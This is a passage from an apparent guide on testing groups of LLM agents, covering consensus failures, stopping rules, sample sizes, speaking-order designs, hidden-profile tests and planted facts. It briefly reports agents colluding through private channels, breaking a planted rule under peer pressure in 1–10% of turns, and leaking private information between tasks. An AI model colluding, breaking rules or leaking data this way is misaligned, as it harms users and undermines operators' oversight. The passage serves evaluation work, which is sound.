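Agents can also fail to finish when their only task is to agree. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to agree on one whole number between 0 and 50. Each agent started with a random number and had no reason to prefer any outcome. In each round, every agent proposed a number, explained it, read the others' proposals and voted on whether to stop. A run ended when two thirds voted to stop or after 50 rounds. It succeeded if all the agents then held the same number and one of them had started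 with it.

Only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded, although no agent was trying to obstruct the group. The success rate was 46.6% with four agents and 33.3% with 16. Most failed runs reached the time limit, and few ended on an improper number. Both models were small. Qwen3-8B succeeded in 15.8% of runs and Qwen3-14B in 67.4%, so stronger models would probably do better.

Mentioning in the prompt that some agents might be malicious made agreement harder. Qwen3-14B's success rate was 59.1% with this warning and 75.4% without it, even though every agent was honest in both cases. A warning meant to make a group more secure can therefore make it more likely to stall.

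The agents would all agree after one exchange of starting numbers if each followed a fixed rule of adopting the lowest number it had seen. Like numbering the forks, this rule gives identical agents a common way to choose between equally good options. It would fail if a malicious agent invented a low number, but more robust rules exist. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) reports that prompted agents often failed to agree even when few enough were malicious for a classical algorithm to guarantee agreement. Adding a classical filter, which discards extreme values before an agent updates its own, restored agreement in complete graphs and improved it in sparser ones.

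Other groups keep working after they should have stopped. MAST, a classification of multi-agent failures from the University of California, Berkeley, includes repeating finished steps and failing to recognise that a task is complete. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives their prevalence as 15.7% and 12.4% respectively. But repetition alone is a poor sign of failure. With Gemini 3 Flash, it appeared in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones, perhaps because careful investigation involves going back over earlier steps. A monitor should instead look for rounds that produce no new evidence, test result or change of vote.

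Agents may also keep switching positions, so that the majority changes from round to round. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) compared debates on the same questions and found that putting one agent in charge reduced this oscillation but not the overall failure rate. A group that stops switching may have settled on the wrong answer. In the same study, agents had agreed too early in 71% of failed debates and 20% of successful ones, so ending every discussion early would be a poor remedy.

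### When to stop and who decides

A unanimity rule lets any agent block a decision, whether through good judgement, stubbornness or malfunction. Suppose each agent independently has a 5% chance of holding out at the end of a discussion. A group of five is then unanimous 77% of the time and a group of 20 only 36% of the time. If only four fifths of the agents have to agree, a group of five reaches a decision 98% of the time and a group of 20 almost always.

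Juries face the same choice. A federal criminal jury in the United States must be unanimous, so one juror can prevent a verdict. If further deliberation doesn't help, the judge can declare a mistrial, and the prosecution may try the case again. In England and Wales, a judge can accept a majority of ten to two once the jury has deliberated for at least two hours. This stops a lone juror from blocking a verdict indefinitely, but it also lets the others outvote a juror who has noticed something important. Unlike copies of one model, jurors also differ in experience and patience, which may help them break a stalemate.

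A group of agents needs a default for when it runs out of time before reaching a decision, just as a defendant remains unconvicted when a jury can't agree. If the action is risky, the agents should hold off and ask a person. The software can pick at random when the choice is harmless and the options are equally good, such as two possible names for a file.

The right number of discussion rounds depends on the task. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) reports that groups settled in 2.0 to 2.3 rounds on school mathematics and general-knowledge questions, but needed 4.1 rounds on average for competition mathematics. It also notes that a majority in one round may shift by the next. Requiring the same majority in two successive rounds adds little computation and helps avoid stopping on a temporary one, though a stable majority can still be wrong.

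A simultaneous round also lasts until its slowest agent replies. In the same experiments, DeepSeek-R1 was the slowest agent in 50% of rounds on school mathematics, GPT-5-mini in 42% and Gemini in 8%, so removing one slow model wouldn't have solved the problem. The software should set a time limit for each reply and record a late agent as absent rather than count its silence as approval.

The agents shouldn't be the only ones to decide when a discussion is over, because they sometimes get stuck by failing to notice that it is. For the release reviewers, the software could allow three rounds of discussion after the sealed verdicts, then count votes and require four out of five for a release. A reviewer who finds a reproducible failure, such as the broken login test, could still block the release alone until someone fixes the fault or shows that the test is wrong. If neither happens by the deadline,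 the change stays unreleased and a person takes over.

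## Testing a group before it is used and after it changes

The release reviewers now have rules for sealing their verdicts, discussing them and reaching a decision. Most of those rules come from experiments on other tasks, and models differ widely in how often they deadlock and how safely they work in teams. An operator can't assume the results will carry over, so running a similar experiment on the group itself is safer.

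### Setting up a fair comparison

The operator needs to compare the planned set-up with one alternative, such as round-robin in place of sealed verdicts. Both should run on the same tasks with the same model versions, prompts, tools and time limits. Changing one setting at a time can miss effects that depend on a combination of settings. For example, speaking order may matter only when agents can see earlier verdicts. If two settings with two options each seem likely to interact, the operator should test all four combinations.

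The baseline also has to account for the amount of communication, so a two-round debate among five reviewers needs to beat a vote among 15 separate answers, which takes as much compute. The other essential baseline is a single agent with the same token allowance. If that agent does as well as the group, the operator can avoid most of these failures by using it instead.

Two groups can have the same task success rate but fail in different ways. A group that deadlocks in 10% of runs and is right in 90% of the rest succeeds 81% of the time. So does a group that never deadlocks but adopts a wrong majority answer in 19% of runs. These failures need different repairs, so the operator should measure each one separately.

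| Outcome | What to record | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity | How often agents drop a right first answer after reading others' answers | The same agents revising alone |
| Collusion | How a pair's rewards and regret differ from the other agents' | The same agents without a private channel |
| Deadlock | Runs that reach the limit unfinished, and work completed | The same agents under another turn order |
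| Task success | Right decisions | A single agent, and separate answers with a vote |

### How many runs a test needs

Suppose the reviewers complete 20 test runs without a deadlock. The true deadlock rate could still be well above zero, and a 95% Wilson interval gives the range of rates that fit the result. For a measured rate *p* in *n* runs, with *z* = 1.96, its two ends are:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

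With no deadlocks, *p* is 0 and the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval simplifies to *z*²/(*n* + *z*²). For 20 runs, that is 3.84/23.84, or 16%. A group that deadlocks in 10% of runs has about a one in eight chance of completing 20 runs without a deadlock. The upper end falls below 5% after 73 runs without a deadlock, and below 1% after 381.

Comparing two settings takes more runs, because both rates are uncertain. If the true rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of runs needed for each setting is roughly:

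*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For rates of 25% and 10%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.1875 + 0.09)/0.0225, or 97 runs per setting. A slightly more exact version gives 100. With only 20 runs per setting, the test would detect the same difference about a quarter of the time.

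| Failure rates to tell apart | Runs per setting |
|---|---|
| 50% and 25% | 55 |
| 25% and 10% | 97 |
| 10% and 5% | 432 |
| 2% and 1% | 2,313 |

If each debate uses 30,000 tokens, distinguishing a 25% failure rate from a 10% one takes about 5.8 million tokens across both settings. Testing for rare failures takes far more, so an operator may do better to prevent them in software, for example by making locks expire.

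These formulas assume independent runs, but repeated runs of one task tend to turn out alike. If each task is run *m* times and the correlation between those runs is *ρ*, dividing the total number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* gives the equivalent number of independent runs. For example, running 20 tasks five times each gives 100 runs, but at a correlation of 0.5 they are equivalent to about 33 independent runs. It is better to use more tasks and repeat each one less.

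Running the same tasks under both settings also helps, because the operator can compare results task by task. In the best case, where every task that fails under the better setting also fails under the worse one, about 50 tasks are enough to tell a 25% failure rate from a 10% one.

Making many comparisons at once raises the chance of a false alarm. Testing four settings for three kinds of failure takes 12 comparisons. If the settings made no difference and the comparisons were independent, at least one would still look significant at the usual 5% threshold 46% of the time. To reduce this risk, the operator can choose the main comparison in advance or apply a stricter threshold. Mazumder and colleagues made 24 comparisons between models and divided the 5% threshold by 24.

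### Testing the speaking order

Three agents have six possible speaking orders, so an operator can run them all. Five agents have 120. A Latin square reduces these to five orders in which each agent takes each position once:

| Order | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C | D | E |
| 2 | B | C | D | E | A |
| 3 | C | D | E | A | B |
| 4 | D | E | A | B | C |
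| 5 | E | A | B | C | D |

If the operator divides 100 runs evenly among these five orders, each reviewer speaks first in only 20. Telling a 25% failure rate from a 10% one would take 97 runs of each order, or 485 in total. If the operator only needs to test one reviewer's position, such as the strongest agent's, comparing two orders directly takes 194 runs.

The square also leaves many speaking orders untested. B speaks directly after A in four of the five orders, and A never speaks directly after B. If B tends to drop its own answer after hearing A, it will do badly in four of its five positions, and the operator may wrongly conclude that B is a weak reviewer.

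Five reviewers, A to E, can speak in 120 different orders, but ten are enough for every reviewer to speak directly after every other reviewer exactly twice. The operator starts with A, B, E, C, D and replaces each letter with the next one (E becomes A), repeating this until there are five orders. Reversing each of these gives the other five. The test leaves out 110 orders, so it could miss an effect that depends on a particular sequence of three speakers.

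### Planting a fact that only one agent holds

Ordinary tasks may never show whether a group uses information that only one member has. Psychologists test this with a hidden profile, a task in which the facts every member has favour a wrong choice. Members can identify the right choice only by pooling the facts they hold separately.

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student president. Candidate A was the best, with eight good points and four bad ones, while the others had four of each. In some groups, every student read everything. In the rest, each student read all of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, though together the four students had all eight.

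Of the 18 fully informed groups, 83% chose A. Of the 38 partly informed groups, only 18% did, even though the instructions had warned students that others might have different information. Discussion did not correct the problem, as about 23% of the partly informed students preferred A beforehand and about 19% afterwards. All seven partly informed groups that chose A had at least two members who had preferred it from the start.

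A fact that more members know is more likely to come up, partly because more people can mention it. If each of four members has a 30% chance of mentioning a fact they know, a fact that all four know comes up 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴), compared with 30% for a fact that only one knows. Stasser and Titus also argue that people mainly mention facts that support the choice they already prefer.

Later research supports this account. A meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, cited in *Consilience* (2026), found that groups discussed much more shared than unshared information and chose correctly less often when the information was split among members. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, found that the quality of a group's decision depended only on how much unshared information its members discussed. An operator should therefore check both the decision and the log for the planted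 fact.

Language models fail in a similar way. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tested 15 models on 65 hidden-profile tasks. In one task, four agents choose where to send people in an emergency. All of them know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to a hill, but only one knows that a dam is about to release water into the river beneath a bridge. Groups were right 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for a single agent that had all the facts. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1%.

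These models are now old, and the 30.1% isn't an estimate of how well groups do on ordinary work. Li and colleagues generated 200 candidate tasks and kept the 57 on which GPT-4.1 usually succeeded with all the facts and usually failed with only its own share of them. They then used 18 of the 65 tasks to find out where groups went wrong.

| Condition | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
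| An extra agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Two rounds of sharing facts and doubts, then a decision | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent first lists all its facts | 92.6% | 98.2% |

When agents listed everything they knew, they had little trouble combining it, so the main failure was not sharing the facts. The size of the improvement is uncertain, because Gemini 2.5 Flash had scored 55% on the full set of tasks, far above its 17.3% here. Even compared with 55%, listing all the facts helped greatly. Simply telling GPT-4.1 agents to share everything worked less well. On three of the tasks, it raised accuracy to 46.7%, while agents that had all the facts from the start scored 73.3%.

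An operator can use the same comparison to find out why a group fails. Giving a single agent all the facts shows whether the task is solvable. If that agent succeeds and the group fails, the operator can then have every agent list its facts before the discussion. If the group now succeeds, its members weren't sharing what they knew. If it still fails, they can't combine the facts, or the software is losing some of them. To test the release reviewers, the operator could plant a fact by giving only one of them a log of the failed login test.

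The test is worth repeating at the size the group will have in use. Discussion raised accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three GPT-4.1 agents, but by less than one point in groups of seven. But the larger groups had different tasks, with only five tasks at each size, so group size may not explain the whole decline.

### Planting marked facts and false beliefs

An operator can follow a fact through a group by attaching a distinctive string to it and searching every later message for that string. Mazumder and colleagues did this with identifiers such as the name of a data source, and measured how far each travelled towards the last agents. In other tests, they gave one agent a false technical claim, and a separate model judged how many later responses endorsed or relied on it. The table shows averages of their published results for four small models.

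| Structure | How far the marked fact travelled | Later responses influenced by the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 76% of the way | 29% |
| Branching tree | 73% | 23% |
| Several agents reporting to one | 54% | 16% |
| Fully connected | 100% | 32% |

Marked facts spread least in the structure where one agent merged several agents' reports. In 47 of the 90 failures there, the merging agent received the fact but left it out. False claims also spread least in this structure, possibly because the merging agent drops anything that appears in only one report, whether true or false. An operator who tests only for false beliefs could therefore choose a structure that also loses valid warnings.

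The evidence on false claims is weaker. Structure made a statistically significant difference for only one of the four models, Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks also differed between structures. An operator can run a cleaner test by planting the same false claim in the same group under two structures.

The planted claim should be plausible, because an obvious error makes a group look safer than it is. In a separate test with Llama 3.1 8B, the share of influenced responses rose from 40% to 81% as the false claim became more plausible. Passing one test with planted content also doesn't predict passing another. GPT-4.1 mini was the best of four models at resisting false claims but ranked third at preserving marked facts.

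Mazumder and colleagues also planted a rule that other agents pressed the target agent to break. The target broke it in 1–10% of its turns, depending on the model. They also planted private information in one task, and 3–5% of those items appeared in the output of a later task. An operator who runs many jobs through the same group needs this second test, because a group could pass every test on a single task and still leak information between tasks.

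### Using the structure to find a fault

When a test fails, the communication graph suggests where to look first. In the study *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, Liu and colleagues describe a typical problem for each of their four topologies:

| Topology | Typical problem | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|
| Layered, as in a chain | Agents withhold or ignore information | Each handoff |
| Centralised, as in a star | The hub's checks don't match the task | The hub's instructions and its summary |
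| Decentralised peers | Agents wait for each other or confuse their roles | Who was waiting for whom |
| Shared message pool | Agents drift from the specification | Which version of the task each agent read |

Another experiment tested whether information about a group's topology helps a language model diagnose failures. The model first read only execution logs and marked which of 14 kinds of failure had occurred. It then repeated the task with the logs plus the group's topology, a description of that topology's typical problems, and the failure rates from 400 earlier logs.

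Liu and colleagues scored the diagnoses by F1, which combines the share of real failures a judge finds with the share of its reported failures that are real, averaged over the 14 kinds of failure. A judge that finds half the real failures, and whose reports are correct a quarter of the time, scores 0.33. With the extra information, a small GPT model's score rose from 0.173 to 0.350. It scored 0.346 when software worked out the topology from the logs. The larger GPT-5.4 improved only from 0.372 to 0.399, probably because it could already infer much of the structure. Liu and colleagues estimate that, for 1,000 runs of one group, the small model costs about 6% as much as GPT-5.4.

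Part of the small model's improvement may not come from knowing the topology itself. Each of the three software frameworks behind these logs appeared with only one topology, so knowing the topology also gave the model information about the framework and its usual failures. On another set of logs, with deliberately inserted faults and more varied frameworks, the small model improved only from 0.304 to 0.321 and GPT-5.4 from 0.320 to 0.356. Even the best of these scores is too low for automatic repairs. The operator can use the diagnosis to decide which messages to read, then confirm it by changing the suspected link and rerunning the same tasks.

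### What official guidance covers

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends several parts of this procedure. The current version, published in May 2026, advises organisations to test agents individually and together, to examine the whole workflow as well as the final output, and to repeat tests with small variations. It names miscoordination, conflict and collusion as risks of using several agents.

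The framework also describes sequential, supervised and "swarm" arrangements and notes that no single architecture suits every task. But its testing advice doesn't mention speaking order, explain how to compare two arrangements or suggest a number of runs. An organisation could follow all of it without learning that its group reaches a different decision when another agent speaks first. More detailed advice may follow. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a notice from the country's digital ministry (MDDI), reported that IMDA was developing separate guidelines for testing agentic applications.

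Other official work focuses on security. In May 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced guidance on adopting AI agents, issued jointly with other US agencies and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes it as a 30-page document on security risks and the first guidance of its kind from those five countries.

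The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) plans security controls for groups of agents. In October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* ("super intelligence" is now the US government's official term for AI) still listed this as a proposed use case, and NIST had posted an outline only for predictive AI. The planned controls cover confidentiality, integrity and availability. Availability could include deadlock, but a group can conform to a wrong answer without any security breach.

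### When to test again

IMDA advises organisations to define in advance what will trigger a review, such as a new model, a modified tool, a different business context or unusual behaviour. It suggests a lighter review for minor changes, such as prompt refinements. However, even a small prompt change can affect how a group of agents behaves. In the shared-memory experiment, one ordinary sentence largely determined whether GPT-6 Astra's agents read each other's entries.

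Four changes to the group itself should always trigger a new test:

| Change | Why it matters | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| A new model in any agent | It may follow, resist or wait for others differently | All the failures, speaking order and the baselines |
| An added agent | There is more to read and more competition for resources | Deadlock, unread or cut-off messages, and a planted fact |
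| A new shared store | It may link agents that the diagram shows as separate | The graph, and whether a marked string reaches other agents |
| A changed order | Another agent may gain the first speaker's influence | Conformity, with the strongest agent first and last |

To test a new shared store, the operator can put a marked string in one reviewer's private workspace before the group seals its verdicts. If the string turns up in another reviewer's context, the first answers are no longer independent.

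Repeating the full experiment after every change would be expensive, so the operator can run a short screen first. Suppose the group used to deadlock in 5% of runs, and the operator does 20 new runs and raises an alarm if four or more deadlock. If the rate hasn't changed, the screen gives a false alarm only 1.6% of the time. If the rate has risen to 25%, the screen detects the rise 77% of the time, but it detects a rise to 10% only 13% of the time. The operator should therefore run the full experiment after changing the model or adding a shared store, even if the screen raises no alarm.
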